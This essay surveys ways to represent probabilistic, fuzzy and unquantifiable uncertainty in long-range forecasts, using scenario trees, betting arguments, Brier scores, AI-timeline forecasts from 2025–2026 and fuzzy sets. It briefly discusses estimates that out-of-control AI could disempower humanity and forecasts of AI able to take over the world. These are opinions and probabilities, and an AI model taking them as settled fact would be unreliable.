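# Representing probabilistic, fuzzy and unquantifiable uncertainty in long-range forecasts

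## Scenario trees and the three kinds of uncertainty they must carry

A long-range forecast describes how some part of the world may stand ten, thirty or a hundred years from now. Governments and firms want such forecasts because they often have to act long before the outcome is clear. The forecasts usually draw on more than one kind of knowledge. For some events, records or measurements support a probability. Forecasters know other quantities only roughly, and can describe some outcomes only in loose words such as "severe disruption". For some important questions, nobody can defend any probability. Forecasters commonly reduce all of this to one figure, such as a 60 per cent chance of an event by 2040. The alternative is to draw the future as a tree and mark where each kind of uncertainty occurs.

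A scenario tree is a branching diagram of how the future may unfold. It starts at a single point, the root, and splits wherever something is still open; each path from the root to a tip is one scenario. Planners use such trees for investment and electricity generation, where somebody must commit before prices or demand are known. Pachón-García, Solà Vilalta and Heredia (2026), in *Scentree*, describe the timetable behind the tree as alternating between decisions and observations, starting with a decision and continuing to the horizon. Each decision may depend only on what the planner has observed by then. Two futures therefore share a path until the planner can tell them apart, so the tree shows when the planner learns which one is coming about. A bare list of complete futures (a "scenario fan") leaves out this information.

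The branching points, or nodes, differ in how they resolve. At a decision node, the planner chooses a branch. At a chance node, events determine the branch, and each branch has a probability. An ambiguity node has branches without probabilities. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) combines all these node types in one tree to work out who bears responsibility for harms such as climate damage. It defines an ambiguity node as one where people know what may come next but cannot justifiably assign probabilities to it. The tips of the tree give the results as gains or losses. A strategy specifies an action for every decision node that the planner may still reach while following it.

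### Working back from the tips

When every uncertain branch has a probability, the planner can find the best strategy by working backward from the tips of the tree. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) illustrate this in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* with a walk in the Lake District. The walker can take a waterproof or leave it behind, and the probability of rain is 0.5. With the waterproof, the walk is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather. Without it, the walk is worth 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. Before deciding, the walker can also buy a newspaper, at cost c, for its weather forecast. There is a 0.6 probability that the newspaper will predict rain, in which case the probability of rain is 0.7. If it predicts dry weather, the probability of rain is 0.2.

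Suppose the walker has bought the paper and it predicts rain. Taking the waterproof is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5, and leaving it is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5, each less c. The walker would take it, so 11.5 − c can replace this whole part of the tree. After a dry forecast the better choice is to leave the waterproof, and the same arithmetic gives 17 − c. One step nearer the root, buying the paper is worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 − c, or 13.7 − c. Without the paper, the walk is worth 12.5 whether or not the walker takes the waterproof, so the paper is worth buying at any price below 1.2.

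This procedure, called backward induction, takes the average at each chance node and keeps the best option at each decision node. The walker could compare all six strategies directly, but a tree with five successive two-way decisions, each followed by a two-way chance event, has over two billion strategies. Backward induction solves it with 341 comparisons. As Huntley and Troffaes point out, the method requires a precise probability for every chance branch, a precise value for every tip, and a planner who wants the best average.

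### A government that may prepare or wait

Suppose a government must decide whether to prepare for disruption by AI or wait. AI progress will be fast with probability 0.6 and slow with probability 0.4. If the government waits, it will lose 40 units in the fast case and 10 in the slow one. Preparing costs 10 units and cuts the loss in each case to a quarter.

| | Fast progress (0.6) | Slow progress (0.4) | Average cost |
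|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40 | 10 | 28 |
| Prepare | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 | 17 |

Preparing costs 17 on average and waiting costs 28. But if progress turns out slow, preparing will have cost the government 12.5, when waiting would have cost 10. If p is the probability of fast progress, waiting costs 10 + 30p on average and preparing costs 12.5 + 7.5p. The two are equal at p = 1/9, so anyone who puts the probability of fast progress above about 11 per cent should favour preparing. A dispute over whether p is 0.5 or 0.7 does not affect the decision, as long as the other numbers hold.

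### What the numbers rest on

The 0.6 is based on a measured trend. Suppose the government defines fast progress as a rise past some threshold on a fixed index of test scores for AI systems. It can extend the trend, look up the errors in earlier projections over the same number of years, and calculate what share of those errors, if applied to the new projection, would put the index past the threshold. The answer may still be wrong, since trends break, but people who disagree about the figure can debate the data and the method.

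The 40 is a rough estimate, because no country has been through this disruption and added up the cost. An economist who reasons from earlier upheavals might say with some confidence that 4 is too low and 400 too high, but would also accept 35. The word "disruption" is also vague. Two officials with the same statistics could disagree over whether a region with 9 per cent unemployment counts as disrupted, and more statistics would not settle it.

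The tree leaves out whether institutions such as courts, schools and regulators will adapt in time. Every loss in the table assumes some answer, as does the claim that preparation leaves only a quarter of the damage. The answer depends on laws that nobody has drafted and on people who are not yet in office. There is no set of similar cases to count, so a forecaster has little basis for assigning a probability of 0.2 rather than 0.8.

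We can distinguish these cases by asking how the forecaster could defend the number against a critic who proposed a different one.

- If the forecaster can point to a record, a measured trend or a known mechanism that favours this probability over others, the uncertainty is probabilistic and belongs at a chance node.
- If the forecaster can rule out only gross changes, and between those limits can say no more than that some values or descriptions fit better than others, the uncertainty is fuzzy.
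- If the forecaster has no objection to any change, and can only list what may happen, the uncertainty is unquantifiable and belongs at an ambiguity node.

The boundaries between these kinds of uncertainty are not sharp. A forecaster may be able to defend a probability "between 0.5 and 0.7" but nothing narrower. Heitzig and Hiller represent this with an ambiguity node whose branches lead to chance nodes with different probabilities. They also give a real case that involves both probabilistic and unquantifiable uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the world could still emit 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 66 per cent probability of keeping warming to 1.5°C. But when several climate models give slightly different predictions, Heitzig and Hiller argue, nobody can assign a probability to one model being more right than the others, so each prediction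 is treated only as a possible outcome. For a modeller who goes by what people reasonably believe, they make the choice of node depend on whether a person could reasonably believe in particular probabilities. That seems right, although the test depends heavily on what counts as reasonable.

### Chance and ignorance

Another well-known division is between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. (Writers on machine learning prefer "aleatoric".) *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) glosses the two words as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". An example from a book by the American economist Frank Knight illustrates both. One man knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each, while another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. The second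 man still cannot say which ball will be drawn, so he has aleatory uncertainty. The first has epistemic uncertainty as well, which he could remove by counting the balls. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same distinction in statistical terms, defining aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of that distribution, which should shrink as data come in.

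The terms aleatory and epistemic describe where a doubt comes from, while the test question sorts doubts by what a forecaster can defend saying about them. Chance nodes therefore can't be reserved for aleatory uncertainty, because ignorance can fall under any answer to the test question. When a coin has already landed under a cup, only ignorance remains, yet people readily put one half on heads. The government's 0.6 mixes ordinary scatter in the pace of research with ignorance of what drives it. Whether institutions adapt is also partly unknown and partly a matter of accident, such as who wins an election, but that mixture has no defensible probability. The boundary of "disruption" is neither random nor hidden, since a person who knew every fact would still find it blurred.

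The older division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also blurry. *JUCAL* concedes that one can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by restating the problem, for instance by measuring additional features of each case. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, argued similarly that if nature is uniform, dice made and thrown alike will fall alike, with no randomness left. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, reports that measures of aleatoric uncertainty were about as good as epistemic measures at spotting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be an epistemic task. It concludes that no exact split exists, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) records a proposal to replace the two categories with a spectrum.

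*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which all the uncertainty about a prediction depends on one hidden binary fact. No amount of data from the setting in which the model operates reduces that uncertainty, but a single observation of a different kind removes it. Uncertainty can therefore be epistemic even if more of the same data would not reduce it. In forecasting, for example, ten more years of AI test scores would improve the estimate of pace but might not help answer the question about institutions.

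### Where the distinctions come from

Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He separated probabilities calculated from first principles, as with a perfect die, from those derived from statistics, as with fires in buildings. Both are harmless to a firm that handles enough cases. A nearly constant share of a champagne maker's bottles will burst, for example, so the loss becomes an ordinary cost. But a manufacturer deciding whether to extend a factory faces a situation so nearly unique that there is no class of similar cases from which to take a frequency, and must rely on an estimate. Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". He did not think the line between them was sharp. He wrote that nothing is wholly unique, and that a person's past judgments can also form a class, which is roughly how people use a forecaster's track record.

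In the same year the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued, in *A Treatise on Probability*, that some probabilities have no numerical value. Reviewing the book, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) held that Keynes had exaggerated the difficulty, in part by supposing that a probability relation holds between any two self-consistent propositions, even "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Keynes (1937) still held his view in *The General Theory of Employment*, where he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention, which he contrasted with roulette.

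The treatment of fuzziness has a separate origin in *Fuzzy Sets*, where Zadeh (1965) proposed a mathematics for classes without sharp criteria of membership and insisted that this imprecision has nothing to do with random variables. The planning literature calls the unquantifiable cases deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) still use this definition in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* to study whether greenery in Copenhagen would lower stress. Deep uncertainty is broader than an ambiguity node, because people who disagree about the model may disagree about which branches belong in the tree, and people who disagree about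 values will assign different numbers to the outcomes at the tips.

The distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty may not matter for action. Knight himself wrote that it makes no difference to conduct in a single, isolated decision. Someone who has to bet without knowing the mix of colours in an urn must act as though the colours were equally likely. Knight added that sensible people hardly ever treat a case as isolated unless their whole fortune or their life is at stake, but a society's long-range plans can come close to that exception. Keynes also granted that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had properly weighed the possible advantages by their probabilities.

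Keeping the three kinds of uncertainty apart may tell the reader of a forecast more than a single number does, but it makes choosing harder, even in the government's small tree. As the tree stands, the government can choose by comparing 28 with 17. If the tree includes an ambiguity node for the institutions, the backward calculation stops at that node because there are no weights for its branches. If a loss at a tip is fuzzy, the average is no longer a single number. The government would then need another rule for choosing.

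## One probability for every branch

The government could resolve its difficulty by assigning probabilities to the ambiguity node. If it assigns, say, a probability of 0.5 to institutions adapting in time, the tree has only decision nodes and chance nodes, and the government can solve it by backward induction from the tips to the root. Anyone who recommends this must explain what the 0.5 means when no record supports it, and why a forecaster without a record should still follow the rules of probability.

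### Probabilities as prices

The standard explanation treats a probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 unit if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the event is that institutions adapt in time, a forecaster who would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at 0.5 has a subjective probability of 0.5, or even odds. At a price of 0.2, the odds would be 4 to 1 against. The price expresses an opinion, so it needs no class of similar cases. Keynes's critic Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed this view in the 1920s and 1930s. They argued that if a person's prices break the rules of probability, a clever bettor can take money from that person whatever happens.

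Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to fast AI progress and 0.5 to slow progress, and there is no third case. The bettor sells the forecaster both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one pays, so the forecaster gets 1 back and loses 0.10 either way. If the two prices had added to 0.9, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 0.90 and collected 1.

A slightly longer version shows why probabilities multiply along a path of the tree. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to fast progress, 0.8 to mass unemployment if progress is fast, and 0.3 to the two together, which should be 0.4. The bettor makes three deals:

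- The bettor buys a ticket on "fast progress and unemployment" from the forecaster for 0.3.
- The forecaster pays 0.8 for a ticket on unemployment, with a full refund if progress is slow.
- The forecaster pays 0.4 for eight-tenths of a ticket on fast progress.

If progress is slow, the 0.8 is refunded and no ticket pays, so the forecaster has received 0.3 and spent 0.4, a loss of 0.1. If progress is fast, the 0.8 is not refunded, but the eight-tenths ticket pays the same amount. If there is also unemployment, the forecaster collects 1 on one ticket and pays out 1 on another, so the loss is still 0.1 with or without unemployment.

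The betting argument requires a forecaster's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't determine what they should be. A forecaster who assigns 0.99 to institutions adapting and 0.01 to their failing is as coherent as one who assigns 0.5 to each. The argument also assumes that a person would buy or sell a ticket at the same price. Someone who would pay up to 0.3 for a ticket but wouldn't sell it for less than 0.7 can also avoid a sure loss. A set of probabilities describes that person better than a single number does.

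Still, whatever the government does is a bet on how fast progress will be. By its own figures, waiting has the lower average cost only if the probability of fast progress is below one in nine. A minister who waits without naming a probability makes the same choice as one who thinks fast progress is very unlikely. I think this is the best reason to write a number down, since other people can then dispute it.

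### Scoring a forecast

Coherent probabilities have to be compared with events to find out whether they are any good. The share of questions a forecaster gets right is a poor measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record means little on questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a better measure in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.6 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

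Forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.6 but may announce any number q. The expected score is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which equals 0.24 + (q − 0.6)². It is smallest when q is 0.6, and announcing 0.9 to look decisive raises it from 0.24 to 0.33. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.6 − 0.2q, and the forecaster would do best to announce a probability of 1.

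Scores depend on how hard the questions are, so they are a fair comparison only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Scoring also requires outcomes, which come too late for long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten compared two AI forecasting systems on a question that can't be settled until 2040. The systems gave probabilities of 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. That agreement is reassuring, but all three could agree because they share a mistake.

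### A date, a spread of dates and a spread of probabilities

When asked when AI will reach some level, many people name a single year. This point estimate may be the most likely year, the median or something else, and readers can confuse them. The research group AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it, but many readers thought the team expected the event by that year.

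A distribution over dates gives a probability for every deadline. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is the scenario's lead author. His distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27 per cent chance of such AI by then. The median was 2030, and there was a 10 per cent chance of a date after 2050. Ord objects that "four years" is a bad summary of such a distribution, because nearly everyone would hear it as "between three and five".

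A distribution over probabilities describes uncertainty about the probability of a single event with a single deadline. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. For a coin picked at random, the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 on heads is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, the same as for an ordinary coin, because only the mean of the distribution matters for a single bet.

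The spread matters again when new evidence arrives. After one toss has landed heads, the ordinary coin still has a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss. The factory's coin now has a 0.82 chance, because the first toss makes it much more likely that the coin is the 0.9 kind. Philosophers call a probability of a probability a second-order probability. It therefore shows how far a forecaster would revise a forecast in response to evidence.

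### The dispute over chained estimates

Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps, and the mean and median of the result can differ several-fold. For example, if two independent steps are each equally likely to have probability 0.1 or 0.9, the four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their mean is 0.25 and their median is 0.09. The fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if both steps happen is 0.25, although the "true" probability is well below that in three of the four cases.

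In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) applied this kind of reasoning to the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Bates, a health economist, adapted a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six conditions must all hold, including that there are strong incentives to build such systems, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that the AI's power grows until people cannot contain it. Forty-two people from online communities interested in the subject gave a probability for each condition. The averages ranged from 57 to 97 per cent, and multiplying them gave 18.7 per cent.

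Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one drawn at random from the respondents for each step. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3 per cent, and about 5 per cent gave a risk of 50 per cent or more. One low answer is enough to make the product low. For example, four steps at 60 per cent, one at 10 per cent and one at 100 per cent give about 1 per cent. Bates summarised the simulations with their geometric mean, 1.6 per cent, and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

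The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent comes from the choice of averages. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, so low values weigh heavily. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back to a probability. In the two-step example, that method gives about 0.13, while the fair price is 0.25. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulated risks was about 9.7 per cent, so summarising them with a geometric mean accounts for a little under half of the fall. The rest arises because the 18.7 per cent was based on geometric means of the odds for each step. With ordinary means, the six steps multiply to about 9.7 per cent without any simulation, just as 0.5 × 0.5 gives 0.25 in the two-step example.

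The simulation method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why nobody has seen alien civilisations, and it suits that question better than it suits Bates's. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe has ten billion other civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but we should not be surprised to see none. The uncertain quantity there is a count, and its average is a poor guide to the chance that it is zero. In Bates's case the uncertain quantity is already a probability, and only its mean matters for a bet.

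Drawing each step's answer from a different respondent also assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. If one hidden fact made the two steps in the small example both unlikely or both likely, the products would be 0.01 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. Someone who is wrong about how hard it is to build safe AI may well be wrong in the same direction about how hard it is to contain AI.

Bates's argument that the spread should influence decisions is stronger. Suppose the harm in the two-step example would cost 100 units, and a safeguard costing 15 would prevent it. At the mean risk of 0.25, the expected loss is 25, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a planner who first learned which of the four cases holds would buy it only in the 0.81 case, and would accept expected losses of 1, 9 and 9 in the others. The average cost would fall from 15 to (1 + 9 + 9 + 15)/4 = 8.5, so the information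 is worth up to 6.5 units. A planner who kept only the mean could not calculate this. Bates therefore urged funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize in a contest, but said the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### How forecasters state AI timelines in 2026

Ord recommends broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow range must assume that almost none of these peers sees more clearly than they do. Many of the experts also hold broad distributions. Ord's own distribution is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Its median is 2038, and its 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

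Ord puts about a one in five chance on such AI arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. A plan based only on the median year would ignore both the chance that AI comes early and the chance that slow projects have time to have an effect. Yet even a broad distribution is precise, because it assigns a single probability to every deadline. Its width shows how much the possible dates vary, but not whether someone else with the same evidence could defend a different distribution.

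Some forecasters include doubts about their own reasoning in the late tail of their forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The probability on dates after 2045 partly represents "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". This is honest, but it combines a belief that progress will be slow with a general distrust of one's own model, and such distrust is no more a reason to expect late dates than early ones.

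The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for the "Automated Coder" milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

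In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) named two "huge weaknesses" in how the model had set this date. The model had relied on the trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete. Nobody knew what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would, and people disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend would bend upward. The update therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, the authors' favourite, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

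A simplified version of the speed-up method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess of this speed-up over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought the current speed-up might be as low as 1.04, in which case the excess needs almost nine doublings and the date moves to spring 2030. If the speed-up starts at 2 but the excess doubles every 3.5 months, a rate that surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after one correction, the date is November 2027.

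Each author then adjusted the full model's output by judgment. Their August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

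According to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 per cent probability by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60. Lifland moved the forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. That inference looks weak to me, since Kokotajlo had supplied the inputs to all three, and the authors granted in a footnote that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

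Less than three months later the forecasts jumped. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, reported in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from this that AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had assigned a probability of less than 4 per cent to an acceleration that large by November.

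All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. This means a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

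### Ordinary updating or a missing kind of doubt

AI had been progressing faster than forecast well before METR's report. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most, as were the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

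The largest forecasting error concerned unsolved problems. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like those of the Millennium Prize in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by December 2027. If the solution is correct, Todd's forecast gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

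Not every forecast was too slow. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd's median for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The misses on test scores also share a cause, so they are not many separate failures. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Neither trend predicted these halfway figures, so if one of the two was going to hold, a distribution with a peak at each would have been more informative.

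There is a fair case that such shifts are simply what happens when good forecasters learn something. Coherent forecasts must move, but the direction of the next move should be unpredictable. The probability for the factory's coin starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.82 after heads or 0.18 after tails, which average 0.5. The AI Futures Project's forecast moved to later dates in 2025, then earlier in April, slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November, which does not look like a steady, foreseeable drift. The table also shows that the authors had not excluded early dates. Raising a probability from 20 to 60 per cent takes evidence that is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a surprising report from inside a leading laboratory could be that strong. Events with a probability of 4 per cent also happen sometimes, and people who make many forecasts are more likely to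 see one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a less flattering version of this answer in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which implies that the distributions were adequate but forecasters were slow to revise them. Mowshowitz thinks many of those who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were going. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and notes that small changes in acceleration can greatly shift the dates of an exponential process.

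Others may suspect that the distributions left out uncertainty about the model itself. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's 1.7-fold figure, the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Those futures had received under 4 per cent of the model's weight, but the whole forecast now depended on them. Requiring them to match an estimate for May 2026 as well made the median later, and simpler extrapolations ran from July 2027 to mid-2028. The August allowances for unknown errors had also pushed dates later, while the surprise pointed to earlier ones.

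Earlier models for forecasting AI show how much a forecast can depend on the model's structure. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development to a well-known model by Ajeya Cotra. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. A range of values for the old model's inputs could not have covered this speedup, because the model had no term for it.

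I lean towards the second answer for the model's output, and less so for the authors' final forecasts, which already allowed for some of this doubt. The evidence is thin. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important data. Nobody outside the company can judge whether 1.7 is the right figure, and it is too early to check against what happens in 2027.

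A defender of precise probabilities can reply that doubt about a model can be given a probability too. Suppose a forecaster in August had put 0.9 on the existing model, which gave the November reading a probability of 0.04, and 0.1 on a rival that gave it 0.4. The reading would have raised the rival's probability to 0.04/(0.036 + 0.04), or just over half, and the forecast would have shifted smoothly. This works when somebody has built the rival model. If the 0.1 stands only for "something we have not thought of", the forecaster cannot calculate how much the evidence should change it, because it makes no prediction to compare with the evidence.

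## Vague outcomes and rough estimates: fuzzy sets and possibility distributions

In the government's tree, the word "disruption" was vague and the loss of 40 was a rough estimate. The same mathematics can represent both problems, and people often confuse the two uses. A fuzzy set describes a word without a sharp boundary, while a possibility distribution describes rough knowledge of a quantity that has a definite value. In both, the planner gives values a grade between 0 and 1. A grade of 0.4 in a fuzzy set means that a case is borderline, and more facts would not settle it. In a possibility distribution, the same grade means that a value fits poorly with what the planner knows, and a measurement would settle whether it is correct.

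### Words without a sharp boundary

Many forecasts about AI depend on vague words. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. People can accept both definitions and still disagree about how much work is "most" and which changes are "comparable". Newer milestones are narrower but still somewhat vague. For example, if an AI beats the best human researchers on some projects and loses to them on others, it may be unclear whether it meets the AI Futures Project's "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone.

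An ordinary set, such as the even numbers, either contains a thing or does not. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which gives each thing a grade from 0 to 1. Zadeh introduced the idea in a 1965 paper, using the example of numbers "much greater than 1", where 10 might have a grade of 0.2, 100 a grade of 0.95 and 500 a grade of 1. He described such a function as precise but subjective. The grade for "not A" is one minus the grade for A. The grade for "A and B" is the smaller of the two grades, and the grade for "A or B" is the larger.

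Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI will be "transformative" by 2030, and goes by the share of remote jobs that AI can do. The figures here are only illustrative:

| Share of remote jobs AI can do | Probability | Membership in "transformative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.44 |

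Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, calls this total, 0.44, the probability of a fuzzy event. The formula is P(A) = Σ μ(x)p(x), where μ(x) is outcome x's grade of membership and p(x) is its probability. With a sharp threshold, the answer depends heavily on the cutoff the forecaster chooses. The probability is 0.7 if "transformative" means at least 50 per cent of remote jobs, 0.3 if it means at least 80 per cent, and 0.1 if it means at least 95 per cent.

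A grade can mean the share of people who would apply the word. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, apply this interpretation to "young". They give a probability to each range of ages that the word might mean, and the grade of an age is the total probability of the ranges that contain it. The grades in the table would fit ten readers, of whom four set the threshold at 50 per cent, five at 80 and one at 95. Four would then call the 50 per cent outcome transformative, nine the 80 per cent outcome and all ten the 95 per cent outcome. Averaging the three threshold answers over these readers gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.44 again. So 0.44 is the probability that a reader picked at random will call AI transformative in 2030.

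The average does not show how much of the uncertainty is about what the word means. If AI were certain to do 50 per cent of remote jobs, the average would be 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if AI had a 0.4 chance of doing 95 per cent of them and a 0.6 chance of doing 20 per cent. A government would plan quite differently for these two cases. Forecasters should therefore publish the probabilities and grades as well as the average, which also lets readers substitute their own grades.

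Zadeh also gave rules for longer phrases. "Very" squares each grade, so borderline cases lose the most. The grades for "very transformative" are 0, 0.16, 0.81 and 1, and its probability is 0.33. Likelihoods can also be vague. *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (Zadeh, 1985) asks how to represent "it is very likely that Mary is young". Zadeh's method grades each probability by how well it fits "very likely". One curve in the 1978 paper gives a grade of 0 to every probability up to 0.6, and about 0.77 to a probability of 0.9. By that standard, the claim that AI is very likely to be transformative by 2030 contradicts the table.

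Many forecasters would avoid this vagueness by fixing a sharp criterion. Forecasting contests usually do so because the Brier score requires a yes-or-no outcome. That is reasonable for a contest, but the probability then depends on a criterion that readers may not notice. Someone who hears that AI has a 0.7 chance of being transformative may not realise that half of the ten readers would choose a criterion for which the chance is 0.3.

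Judges can also score forecasts without drawing a line. If AI turned out to do 50 per cent of remote jobs, they could grade the outcome as 0.4, and a forecast of 0.44 would score (0.44 − 0.4)². Forecasters would still get the best expected score by announcing the average grade they expect. But the judges would have to publish the grades in advance, which is no easier than agreeing on a line. Where the outcome has a natural scale, it is usually best to forecast a quantity on that scale, such as the share of jobs, and leave out the vague word. Fuzzy sets are more useful when a law or company policy already contains the word, or when no single scale captures its meaning.

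Critics also object that membership grades have no agreed source. A poll could supply them, though AI researchers and care workers might give different answers. In this example, the choice of grades affects the result less than the choice of threshold. Lowering the two middle grades to 0.3 and 0.8 gives a result of 0.38, and raising them to 0.5 and 1 gives 0.50, while moving the threshold from 50 to 80 per cent lowers the result from 0.7 to 0.3.

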